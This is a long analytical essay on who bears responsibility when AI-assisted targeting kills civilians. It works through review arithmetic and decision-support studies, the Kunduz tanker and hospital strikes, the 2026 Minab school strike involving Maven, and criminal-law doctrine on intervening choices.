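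The cadets were not experienced officers, and no superior was waiting for their answer. They also had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a Lavender reviewer started with a name the software had already marked. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see a recommendation, because a similar technique reduced excessive trust in AI in a study of meal planning. Reviewers who see the machine's answer first might therefore do worse than the cadets.

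Decision support can also correct people's mistakes. Holbrook's participants were more likely to change their minds when the robot's random objection happened to be right than when it was wrong. Kahn and colleagues describe a case in which following the system would have saved lives. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

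Better software can make its users less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found people miss more of a system's errors when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. There is little evidence from actual strikes. Shabibi found no sign that Maven's early use in Somalia, starting in December 2017, reduced harm to civilians, but the number of strikes that used it is still classified.

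### The list and the review together

Suppose software and analysts nominate 1,000 people, and 100 of the nominations are wrong. A hurried reviewer catches 10 percent of the errors and a careful one catches 60 percent. A commander then asks for a looser list of 2,000, of which 400 are wrong. If neither reviewer rejects any correct nominations, and both catch the same share of errors on the longer list, then

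*wrong strikes = wrong nominations × (1 − share of errors caught)*

| | Hurried review | Careful review |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 nominations, 100 wrong | 90 | 40 |
| 2,000 nominations, 400 wrong | 360 | 160 |

The number of wrong strikes depends on both the list and the review. Careful review prevents more than half of the wrong strikes on either list, so the final approval is more than a formality. But careful review of the looser list still lets through more errors than hurried review of the shorter one. To get back down to 40 wrong strikes, reviewers of the looser list would have to catch 90 percent of its errors while reading twice as many files.

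There are 40 wrong strikes at the start. Hurrying the review adds 50, loosening the list adds 120, and doing both adds 320, which is 150 more than the two increases combined. The extra 150 occur because the looser list contains more errors for a hurried reviewer to miss. Nobody can assign them to the commander alone or to the reviewer alone, since either could have prevented them.

Percentages can hide the difference. With hurried review of the shorter list, 900 of 990 strikes hit the right person. With careful review of the looser list, 1,600 of 1,760 do. Both rates are 91 percent, so a military that reported only this figure would appear equally accurate in both cases, although the first campaign made 90 wrong strikes and the second made 160.

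Ben Daniel argues that when software produces targets by the thousand and officers approve them in seconds, we can learn very little from a human signature about who dies or how many. The example supports this, since an officer could have signed off on every strike in all four results. Ben Daniel also argues that the laws of war apply to attacks one at a time and so don't account for the total. Each of the 360 wrong strikes in the example could likewise look like an isolated mistake to the officer who approved it.

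### When agents write the summary and the options

In February 2026 Anthropic, an AI company, refused to let its language models be used in fully autonomous weapons. Villar objects that this treats the presence of a human as the main safeguard. Before the officer reads anything, an agent, meaning a language model that carries out a task in several steps, could search the intelligence, choose the reports that seem relevant, draft several ways to attack and write the half page that the officer will read.

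Such an agent would affect both the list and the review. Suppose the careful reviewer catches 60 percent of errors by reading the full files, which may include a report that a man left Hamas years ago. If the reviewer relies on the agent's summary instead, and in half of the wrong cases it omits the report that reveals the error, the reviewer catches only 30 percent. On the shorter list, wrong strikes rise from 40 to 70, even though the reviewer is just as careful.

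Human staff can leave things out too, and commanders have always seen mostly what their staff choose to present. But several people usually work on a folder, and one of them may remember a report that was left out. If copies of the same model find the target, check the evidence and write the summary, they may all make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

The agent could also decide which options the officer sees. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten flights run into trouble and had seven seconds each time to choose an action or reject all the options. An AI system offered some people all six possible actions and limited others to four, two or one. The options always included the right action, except in the last flight, where every action led to a crash.

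Afterward, people with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash than people with more. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six, even though the AI had already ruled out most of the possibilities and none of the actions could have saved the last drone. Having a choice was apparently enough to make people feel responsible. An officer who picks the smallest of three bombs for a house may likewise feel that he or she has made the decision, even though the agent never offered the option of watching the house for another day.

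Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. This is weak evidence about military officers, because the participants were volunteers recruited online and only a parcel drone was at stake. Rejecting everything also could not save the drone, whereas refusing a strike can save a family. The AI improved accuracy only when it left participants a single action. Faas and colleagues ask whether human oversight makes sense when it works best without a real choice. Perhaps it doesn't for a parcel drone and a perfectly accurate AI, but nobody has shown that any targeting system is close to perfect.

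The wording of advice also matters. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had spent three months in command exercises with either a robot or a human adviser. In an imaginary war, the cadets could save all the civilians, which would lead to about 6 million deaths in total, save all the soldiers, which would lead to about 4 million, or choose a compromise. After the adviser recommended keeping total deaths as low as possible, 30 cadets changed their answer. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed it again. The robot and the human had almost the same influence.

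Some cadets may have changed their answers because the researchers asked again, since there was no comparison group that answered repeatedly without advice. The dilemma was also far larger and more abstract than a decision about whether to strike one house. But the advice changed only the emphasis, not the facts, and an officer who weighs civilian deaths against military advantage makes the same kind of judgment as the cadets. A summary that opens with the soldiers a militant might kill could lead to a different decision from one that opens with the children in the house, even if both contain the same information.

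### When approval is a real choice

Approval is a real choice if the officer has time to find an ordinary error, information that doesn't come from the system that proposed the target, the authority to refuse, and enough freedom to use that authority. Outsiders need a record of refusals to tell whether officers ever use it.

The official claims are weakest on time, since neither government has promised officers a minimum number of minutes per target. Israeli military sources acknowledged to The Jerusalem Post that more mistakes happen in operations such as the hostage rescue of June 2024, when people have less time to understand the battlefield. Officers reviewing a long list of names surely also make more mistakes when they have less time.

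The Israeli rules on independent information are good on paper. The IDF requires analysts to make "independent examinations" of each target, and the seven-stage process adds a second intelligence officer. But two people who look at the same phone records don't have independent information. Human Rights Watch argues that no targeting decision should rest solely on a machine-learning tool's recommendation. An officer who checked only that a target was male could claim to meet that standard, because the decision would also rest on that check, even though it can't distinguish a militant from his brother. Human Rights Watch also asks for sufficient scrutiny, which is harder to satisfy with a token check.

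The official account is most convincing on who has the authority to refuse a strike. Lawyers can return a plan, and commanders can reject a strike. The official told i24NEWS that a casualty number determines when a more senior officer must approve, and doesn't give anyone permission to kill that many people. The Jerusalem Post also reports that meeting the number never leads to automatic approval. Officers were therefore formally free to refuse, but a prime minister who demands 5,000 targets and superiors who count them make it harder to refuse.

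Neither military has published how many nominations its officers refuse. A refusal rate alone could mislead, because the hurried reviewer in the example rejects 1 percent of the shorter list, and so would a perfect reviewer if only 1 percent of a list were wrong. A military could tell the two apart by mixing files it knows to be false into the reviewers' work and counting how many they catch. It could publish the result without revealing any real targets. Until a military does something like this, its assurance that a human approved every strike could be equally true of the campaign with 360 wrong strikes and the one with 40.

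## What the crew that fires can still decide

After an officer approves a strike, somebody still has to carry it out. How much that person can decide depends more on how much of the target they can see than on their distance from it.

A ship's crew launches a cruise missile at coordinates that other people supplied. The sailors can check that the numbers match the order, but the numbers don't show whether the target is a barracks or a school. Bomber crews in 1945 could at least see whether there was a city below them. An official quoted in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) blamed long-outdated coordinates from another agency for the Tomahawk strike on the school in Minab.

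A pilot watching the target sees buildings, vehicles and moving figures, and can wait, ask questions or suggest an alternative. A drone crew thousands of miles away may see more than sailors who are much closer. A soldier at a checkpoint sees a driver's face and hands, and may notice that the driver is reaching for papers rather than a gun.

| Test | Missile crew with supplied coordinates | Aircrew or drone crew watching the target | Soldier facing a person |
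|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Almost none | Some, through timing and aim | Usually decides who is shot |
| Difference | Small if another ship can fire instead | Large if aircraft are scarce or people are about to leave | Usually large |
| Discretion | Can refuse, but rarely has grounds to | Can delay, question or propose an alternative | Wide, but often only for seconds |
| Knowledge | A location and an order | Shapes and movement, seldom identities | Face, hands and behavior |
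| Stopping | Until launch, or later if the missile still takes orders | Until release, or between shots | Until the trigger |

The soldier formally has the most control but often has the least time to decide. A car at 50 kilometers an hour covers 100 meters in about seven seconds, so the officer who chose an unlit road for the checkpoint also affects who dies there. A soldier sent to kill a named man has much less choice about whom to kill than a soldier at a checkpoint.

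Aircrews vary the most. Investigators have reconstructed two air strikes near the Afghan city of Kunduz, in 2009 and 2015, almost minute by minute.

### The fuel tankers, 2009

On September 3, 2009, insurgents hijacked two fuel tankers, killed one of the drivers and got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River, about seven kilometers from a German base. They brought in people from nearby villages to siphon off fuel. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021), an American aircraft found the tankers shortly after midnight, and its video showed several vehicles and numerous people. An informant reported by phone that no civilians were there.

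Colonel Georg Klein, who commanded the base, said he turned down a proposal for this first aircraft, a B-1 bomber, to strike. SPD-Fraktion (2011), the Social Democratic group in the German parliament, points out that he approved an attack more than an hour later, although the tactical situation had not changed.

By then the bomber had left, low on fuel. Headquarters would send replacements only if troops were in contact with the enemy, so Klein declared that they were, although no soldiers were near the sandbank. Two American F-15s arrived at about 1:10 a.m. Their pilots recommended heavier bombs than Klein wanted, but they also proposed a "show of force", a low pass over the tankers to scatter the people around them. Klein refused and ordered them to bomb. At 1:49 they dropped two 500-pound bombs. The dead included two sons of a villager, Abdul Hanan, aged twelve and eight.

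Nobody has established how many people died. A German parliamentary inquiry found reports of between 14 and 142 deaths. An Afghan commission counted 99, including 30 civilians, while United Nations staff counted 74 civilians. Germany later paid $5,000 each to the families of 91 people.

The pilots could see a crowd, but from the air they could not have told Taliban and civilians apart because, as the German federal prosecutor noted, both dressed alike. They also depended on the command center for the informant's reports. They could have warned the crowd with a low pass without knowing who was in it. Villagers and fighters alike would probably have run, and the pilots could then have bombed the stranded tankers. But a warning would have defeated Klein's other aim, killing the fighters, and the prosecutor thought this was reason enough not to give one.

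By the difference test, the pilots probably mattered a great deal. Klein had obtained their aircraft only by making a false declaration, and the villagers were unlikely to stay on the sandbank until he found other aircraft. If the pilots had refused to drop the bombs, many of the people there might have gone home.

### What the courts decided about the colonel

In March 2010 the federal prosecutor opened a criminal investigation against Klein and the sergeant who had spoken to the pilots, and closed it five weeks later. Under the German law on international crimes, Klein could be guilty only if he had been certain that the strike would do disproportionate harm to civilians. The prosecutor believed Klein's statement that he had expected no harm to civilians, which fitted the informant's reports, the late hour and the distance to the nearest village. Klein had put at least seven calls through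 to the informant. The prosecutor found the elements of murder under ordinary criminal law, but concluded that the strike was lawful under international law, which gave Klein a defense. The prosecutor added that even if Klein should have expected several dozen civilian deaths, these would not have been out of all proportion to the military advantage.

The parliamentary inquiry was more critical. In 2011 it concluded that Klein had violated some of the rules of engagement, that the strike could not be considered proportionate, and that he should not have ordered it. It still found his decision understandable, because he had acted to protect his soldiers.

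Hanan tried to force a prosecution, but an appeal court in Düsseldorf rejected his application on formal grounds. In 2015 the Federal Constitutional Court found the investigation adequate. In a separate compensation case, the Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that Klein could not objectively have foreseen the presence of civilians and had taken all feasible precautions.

Hanan also took Germany to the European Court of Human Rights. According to the Court's announcement, reprinted in Blätter's *Die deutschen Ermittlungen zum Kunduz-Angriff waren ausreichend* (2021), the judges unanimously found no violation of the right to life. But Hanan had complained about the investigation, so the judges did not decide whether Klein should have ordered the strike.

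Mehta (2021), in *Tailoring the Jurisdiction of the ECHR*, called the finding unconvincing but thought it significant that the Court had held Germany to a duty to investigate at all. ECCHR's *ECtHR Grand Chamber heard Kunduz airstrike case* accuses the German government and military of repeatedly putting their own interests ahead of prosecuting those responsible. ECCHR is not neutral, since its founder, Wolfgang Kaleck, was Hanan's lawyer. None of these courts judged the pilots.

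### The hospital, 2015

The crew of an American AC-130 gunship had more time on October 3, 2015, and asked more questions. They were supporting US Special Forces and Afghan troops, who wanted them to fire on a building held by the Taliban. An emergency call had made them take off 69 minutes early, without all the information they would normally have reviewed, according to Stars and Stripes' *16 military personnel punished for deadly hospital airstrike in Afghanistan* (2016). Shortly after they arrived, they had to evade a surface-to-air missile. The Afghans had supplied the right coordinates, but the gunship's equipment malfunctioned and directed the crew to an open field.

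The crew had also seen a large compound that roughly matched the target's description. It was a hospital run by Doctors Without Borders, about 400 meters from the Taliban building. According to *Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'* (2016), the crew circled for more than an hour, doubting that this was the right place and repeatedly asking the ground team to confirm it. The air controller on the ground knew which building the team wanted but could not see the one the crew was looking at.

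The sensor operator rechecked the coordinates, found the right building, and told the rest of the crew that the coordinates pointed to a different compound, not the field or the hospital. Air Force Times' *Pilots, crew of AC-130 gunship acknowledged confusion before striking Kunduz hospital* (2016) reports that the navigator did not pass this on and instead asked for a description of the target. The reply mentioned an outer wall with several buildings inside, which fit the hospital just as well. Perhaps the crew distrusted the equipment because it had already been wrong once.

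According to the *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* by CENTCOM, the US command responsible for the region, the crew opened fire at about 2:08 a.m. At 2:19, hospital staff began telling American officials that they were under attack. Their messages went through several levels of command before the Special Forces commander on the ground understood what was happening and halted the strike at 2:38. The gunship kept firing for 19 minutes after the first warning, almost two thirds of the attack. Investigators counted at least 30 dead. Doctors Without Borders later put the number at 42, including 14 of its staff.

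By the five tests, this crew decided much more than the F-15 pilots did. Nobody had nominated the hospital or approved an attack on it, so the crew, with the ground team's help, selected it by mistake. No second aircraft was waiting to attack, so holding fire would have saved everyone inside. The crew had enough discretion to circle for an hour and could have stopped after any shot. They failed only the knowledge test, and a feasible check might have helped. Doctors Without Borders had given American officials the hospital's coordinates, and the military had entered them correctly in its database of places not to strike. The crew had no ready access to the database, but someone on the radio might have checked it.

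### Who was disciplined

General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, concluded that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. He did not call these violations war crimes, a term CENTCOM (2016) said is typically reserved for intentional acts. The investigators found that nobody in the aircraft or on the ground knew the target was a hospital.

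The military disciplined 16 people, including a two-star general, the gunship's crew and Special Forces soldiers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital* (2016). Campbell removed one officer from command and ordered that officer and four other people out of Afghanistan. Others received reprimands, counseling or retraining, and boards reviewed the flight certification of three aircrew members. All these measures were administrative, although a reprimand can limit an officer's career.

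The military also now loads the no-strike list into aircraft systems before takeoff, so a crew that leaves in a hurry still has it. The gunship's crew already had the power to hold fire, and the list would have given them a reason to do so.

### The last chance to prevent a death

A defender of the traditional focus on the shooter can argue that the last person who can prevent a death decides it. Even after planners and analysts have done their work and a commander has signed off, nobody is killed if the crew holds fire. The crew also has the latest information, and may be the only people who know that a light has gone on in the house.

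The premises are mostly right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. A strike needs both the commander's order and a crew to fire, and the crew's part isn't more necessary because it comes last. Klein could have prevented the deaths on the sandbank at 1:48 as surely as the pilots could. The shooter also isn't always the last person with a chance to prevent a death. At the hospital, the last person was the commander on the ground, who learned of the mistake while the crew was still firing.

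The argument does show that the shooter has a special role when something changes late, such as a child walking into view. The legal duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful would have little effect if nobody at this stage could act on such a change.

Critics reply that a crew without information about its targets has no real choice, even if it can refuse to fire. Suppose a missile crew receives 100 approved targets, five of them wrong, and has no way to tell which. If the crew refuses 20 at random, it will on average stop one wrong strike and 19 correct ones. That leaves 80 strikes, four of them wrong, which is still 5 percent. An aircrew that recognizes three of the five mistakes and refuses only those leaves two wrong strikes out of 97, or about 2 percent.

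The crew can still choose whether to take part, though not whom to spare. A sailor who cannot tell which coordinates are wrong can refuse to launch anything, and one who has heard that the target lists are out of date knowingly accepts a risk by launching. The crew could also easily fix some of its ignorance by asking when somebody last checked the target. An answer of ten years ago would be a good reason to wait. Whether the crew gets an answer depends on people earlier in the kill chain.

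### When the weapon finishes the approach by itself

Suppose a pilot is steering an attack drone toward a truck, and jamming cuts the radio link when the drone is two kilometers away. Software keeps the truck in view and flies the drone into it. At 180 kilometers an hour this takes 40 seconds. In that time the driver could stop and pick up two children, and the pilot, who chose the truck, could not call off the attack.

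The drone's pilot cannot change the outcome after the link fails, just as a crew cannot redirect an unguided bomb after dropping it. The American crews in Ramadi who steered laser-guided bombs away from civilians could still change their minds after release. The drone's pilot has to decide before the link fails whether to begin the approach, from how far away, and whether to wait for a clearer view of the truck and the road.

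A developer could program the drone to turn away if more people appear beside the truck. This would restore some of the power to stop the attack, but it would depend on a rule that someone wrote months earlier, knowing nothing about this truck. If the software may also choose a different truck after losing the first one, the pilot has decided only that the drone will attack a truck in the area. The software selects which one, so the drone meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

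## The Minab school strike, traced stage by stage

On Saturday, February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town near the Strait of Hormuz. Saturday is a school day in Iran. Bombs had started falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and teachers were calling parents to pick up their children early. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* describes a father who lived nearby and came at once for his ten-year-old son. He offered a ride to two relatives, aged six and seven, who said their own father was on the way. He heard the explosions ten minutes after leaving.

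Airwars (2026) collected accounts that put the first missile at 11:16 or 11:20, although the provincial governor said 10:45. A second missile followed, less than a minute later according to one teacher, and some reports mention a third. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* estimates that 170 to 264 students were at the school.

Iranian state media gave death tolls of 168 and 175. In April the Minab prosecutor lowered the official figure to 156, made up of 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the maximum death toll at 168. An apparently older passage in its record gives a minimum of 152.

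### What officials have admitted

American officials have said little on the record. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in March that the Pentagon was investigating and that "we never target civilians". President Trump first blamed Iran, then conceded in July that old intelligence or an American mistake might have caused the strike, though he doubted anyone would ever establish what happened. Admiral Cooper, the head of US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

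Almost everything else about the American side comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may want to shift blame to another office. By March 11 they had told The New York Times (2026) that a preliminary inquiry found the United States responsible. NPR reported the same day that the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation (*Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, Michigan Public, 2026).

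A general from outside Central Command led that investigation and submitted a report in April. Central Command then kept the report, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) normally also reviews all the satellite pictures and other intelligence after such a strike, but nobody had ordered it to. One official told CNN that the independent investigation replaced this review, but another source said both could have gone ahead at once.

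In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would stay closed until after the November 3 midterm elections, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026), citing Bloomberg. The Pentagon had still not released it by November 26, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what it had done.

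The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran expressed deep shock within days of the strike, The Kathmandu Post (2026) reported. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that UN-backed experts cited possible American war crimes in Iran in September. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, goes further and reports that the UN called the strike a likely war crime. Human Rights Watch (2026) had argued in March that the military clearly failed to take all feasible precautions.

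### A school listed as a military site

The school building once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Satellite pictures examined by The Washington Post show a wall between the school and the base from 2015 and separate entrances by early 2016. The New York Times found that the watchtowers were also gone and that the school had three new public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and walls painted blue and pink. The school was also in Iranian business listings, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

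The American target database still listed the building as military. One unnamed source told The Washington Post that the entry said "factory", while another knew only of an arms depot in the same area. An Iranian news agency mentions a furniture and appliance workshop in the school complex, which might explain the "factory" label.

In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times report, reports that the tool was not linked to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s, and staff still enter much of its content by hand. The DIA is years behind schedule in replacing it, and congressional auditors warned of its long-standing faults in 2020. An official told the Associated Press that the people who developed targets did not know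 the building was a school.

Staff reviewed the building several times after that without correcting the entry. They reportedly used a seven-year-old picture. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the school's painted walls and soccer pitch had already been visible from space for a year, so its age can't fully explain the mistake. Perhaps the picture was too coarse, or the reviewers checked only that the building was still standing.

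The site may also have received little attention because the DIA had long prioritized Iran's missiles over its navy. Retired General Jack Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 it was hard to find people to do it.

### Fewer people to protect civilians

In 2022 the Pentagon started a program to reduce civilian harm, which called for mapping civilians' locations before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the program in 2025. Bloomberg's September investigation, as Erfan summarizes it, found that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before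 the strike.

Suppose such a team worked 12 hours a day for two weeks to review 1,000 targets. Ten people could spend about 100 minutes on each target, but one person could spend only about ten minutes. A hundred minutes is plenty of time to look at a recent picture and search for the address online.

The cuts also stopped work on updating the no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites, according to Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official who worked on civilian harm. But Bryant told the Associated Press that the list was already known to be out of date, so the school might have been missing from it anyway. The cuts made the mistake harder to catch, but nobody has shown that the old team would have caught it.

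### More than a thousand targets in a day

Trump ordered the war, and the military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to the September investigation, the order for such a large assault left staff far less time to finalize targets than in earlier conflicts.

CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed database warnings that some of the intelligence was badly out of date and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (2026) adds that the platform used to develop targets had repeatedly prompted staff to re-verify old intelligence.

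This is probably the most damaging claim about the strike. Many of the other failures involve people who didn't know anything was wrong, but these commanders had a reason to doubt the data. The strength of that reason depends on how many entries carried a warning. If only ten did, ignoring them was reckless. If 600 out of 1,000 did, the warnings could not have singled out the school, but that many warnings would have been a good reason to postpone the whole list.

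Central Command reviewed its targets before the war. But vetting is officially optional, and it is unclear whether anyone vetted this list. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign.

### Maven, approval and launch

Nobody has produced evidence that AI first identified the school as a target. The building had been in the database for years, and a former defense official told The Washington Post that it would be surprising if it hadn't already been on a target list.

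Maven's later role is less clear. The Washington Post reports that the system suggested targets for the campaign, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. The New York Times reports that Central Command officers created the school's coordinates from DIA data. Both reports could be true, since officers may have entered or approved those coordinates in Maven. No public record shows how Maven handled or ranked the school's entry.

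The sources also disagree about the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which was part of Maven at the time. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude doesn't directly create targets, but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology probably hadn't caused the mistake, which they called a common human error. Semafor's sources also blamed people, and Semafor argued that AI probably wouldn't have made this error because it can take in far more information than a human team. By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry were citing overreliance on AI as a contributing cause. These accounts are consistent if people made the original mistake and then relied on software that helped them finish the list too fast to notice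 it.

Semafor is probably right that AI could have found the school, and software that searched public listings for every address might well have saved the children. But Maven didn't do that in February. It cut the time needed to build target lists from hours to minutes, which made it easier to strike 1,000 places without looking at them closely.

A three-star commander usually approves targets like this one, according to The Washington Post, but nobody has publicly identified who approved the school. Cooper said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. A human may have made the final decision at Minab, but the person who approved the strike apparently didn't know what the building was. The ship's crew then launched the missiles at the coordinates they received. The Associated Press counted at least five buildings hit in the compound.

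### The five tests

The answers below depend partly on unnamed sources, and the published inquiry may change them.

| Person or office | Selection | Difference | Discretion | Knowledge | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst who wrote the 2019 note | None | Large, if the note had reached the database | Unclear | Recognized the changes | None known |
| DIA staff responsible for the database | Marked this building as military | Large | Wide, over several years | Could easily have found out | Could correct the entry before the war |
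| Central Command's target staff | Prepared the coordinates | Large, if they had checked | Limited by time | Could have found out | Could raise a doubt |
| Hegseth, over the staff cuts | None | Uncertain | Very wide | Could foresee fewer checks | Could cancel the strikes |
| Trump, over the order for war | Very little | Large | Widest of all | No sign of knowing about the school | Could cancel the war |
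| Commanders who bypassed the warnings | Kept the building on the list | Large | Real, but under pressure | Had warnings of old data | Could hold the target back |
| Maven's developers and Pentagon managers | Designed how it ranked targets | Uncertain | Wide before the war | Could foresee old data | None known on the day |
| Ship's crew | None | Small if another ship could fire | Very little | Coordinates | Until launch |

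The commanders come closest to passing every test. They didn't put the building in the database, but they could have taken it off that day's list, and they had a warning that the data was old. The analyst had the most important fact, but there is no sign that he or she knew about the planned strike.

Choosing the building was also different from choosing the victims. Whoever set the hour of the attack largely determined that children would be inside, presumably without thinking about a school. Which children were killed then depended on whose parents arrived first.

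### Choices that would have saved them

Any one of several people could have saved the children, even if everyone else had acted as they did. If the DIA had entered the analyst's finding in the target database, the building would almost certainly have come off the list. If a reviewer had compared the entry with a recent picture, the playground would have shown that something was wrong. If the commanders had held back every target that carried a warning until somebody checked it, the school would at least have survived the first morning.

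A night strike would also have saved them, even with every database error uncorrected, because the school would have been empty. The planners may have had good reasons to attack in the morning, but they could have gone ahead with the rest of the opening attack and hit this fixed site later, unless they thought destroying it was urgent.

It is less certain that striking fewer targets on the first day would have helped. Trump had made Iran's navy a top priority, so a list of 300 targets might still have included the base and, with it, the school next door. The shorter list would have saved the children only if staff had used the extra time to check the targets. The same is true of a larger civilian-harm team.

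In the invented fuel depot case, the crew's choice made no difference because a second aircraft was close behind. The Minab strike, by contrast, required a series of people to miss or ignore the problem. Each could truthfully say that someone else might have prevented the deaths, but that doesn't show that their own choice made no difference.

### A check that everyone left to someone else

According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's September investigation, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about sites such as Minab, but it didn't. Palantir told Bloomberg it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it.

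The claim that staff expected a flag is plausible, but it comes from unnamed officials and could help them excuse their own failure to check. It also seems to conflict with CNN's report that warnings did appear. Staff may have expected Maven to flag that the building looked like a school, while the existing alerts may have covered only the age of the data. Or the warnings may have reached the commanders but not everyone who worked on the list.

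There was similar reliance throughout the rest of the process. The DIA was supposed to supply the facts about each target, using newer images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency where its own data was old. Central Command was supposed to check what the DIA sent, but its staff used the DIA's label, and some apparently trusted Maven to catch mistakes in it. Maven depended on databases that analysts had to update, and the ship's crew relied on all of this earlier work.

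This can happen without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had mistaken it for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners had assumed the CIA had verified the site.

Adding more checks does little if each person relaxes because the others are there. If several independent checks each catch the same share of the errors that reach them, then

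*errors that remain = original errors × (1 − share caught)ⁿ*

where *n* is the number of checks. Suppose a list contains 20 wrong targets and goes through five checks. If each check catches half the errors, on average fewer than one wrong target remains. If everyone works less carefully and each check catches only a tenth, about 12 remain. And if all five checkers only compare the list with the same outdated entries, all 20 may get through, however conscientious the checkers are.

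### What changed afterward

The Yeshiva World, again citing Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now reexamine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a civilian use. The military has also added more public information to the process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

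These changes address the mistake at Minab fairly directly. They also make it more tempting to leave the checking to Maven, as some staff had reportedly done before the strike. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody will check the results afterward, because then nobody can say whether the tools are making things better or worse. As of July, Central Command allowed only a handful of officers to see what the people involved in the strike had told investigators, while its commanders were still ordering strikes on Iran.

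Maven still can't correct the official target database. If it flags a building as a possible school, an analyst has to enter the correction, and in 2019 nobody did.

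## Whether a later free choice takes over the blame

The staff who left the Minab school listed as a military site in the target database could say that they killed nobody, because a commander still had to approve the strike and was free to refuse. Planners and analysts can make the same defense whenever somebody else decides after them. Lawyers and philosophers have long argued about when this defense works, mostly through cases about drugs, whisky and borrowed guns.

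### The rule in criminal law

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave this defense its best-known form. *Accountability and Intervening Agency* (Bazargan-Forward, 2016) quotes their rule that a second person's act normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility if it is "free, deliberate and informed". The rule applies only if the second person also intends the harm or recklessly risks it, and is not acting in concert with the first. Lawyers say such an intervening choice breaks the chain of causation.

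In 2007 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the rule to a man who had supplied drugs to a user. The user injected them without pressure from anyone and died, so the judges decided that the supplier had not caused the death. They relied partly on Glanville Williams, a scholar of criminal law, who argued that one person can give another reasons to act, or urge them to, but doesn't cause the act as a stove causes a kettle to boil. A sane adult who knows what they are doing and acts without pressure therefore replaces the earlier person as the one responsible. As du Bois-Pedain explains in *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), Williams meant this as a doctrine about whom to hold responsible, not as a scientific theory. Human behavior has causes, and Williams thought judges could consider them in sentencing. Separate rules still covered accomplices.

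Judges disagree about what "informed" means. Peter Farquhar died in 2015 after drinking whisky and taking a sedative. Benjamin Field had provided the whisky, and a jury convicted him of murder. According to the Court of Appeal's *R v. Benjamin Field* (2026), the trial judge told the jurors that Farquhar's decision to drink was informed only if he knew that Field meant the drink to kill him. An appeal court accepted this in 2021, but the Court of Appeal (2026) explains in a summary of its later decision that Field's secret intention did not change the act, because Farquhar knew he was drinking whisky. For this and other reasons, the judges quashed the conviction, ordered a retrial and let the prosecution appeal to the Supreme Court.

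The 2021 court compared Farquhar to a weak swimmer whose false friend promises to help if anything goes wrong. Du Bois-Pedain objects that the friend's lie makes the swim more dangerous, but a host's hidden wish doesn't make whisky stronger.

By this reasoning, an officer who approves a strike needs to know what the strike will do and how likely the target is to be a mistake, but not what the analyst privately hopes for. If somebody lowers the cut-off score without telling the officer, each name is more likely to be a mistake, so the officer, like the swimmer, isn't making an informed choice.

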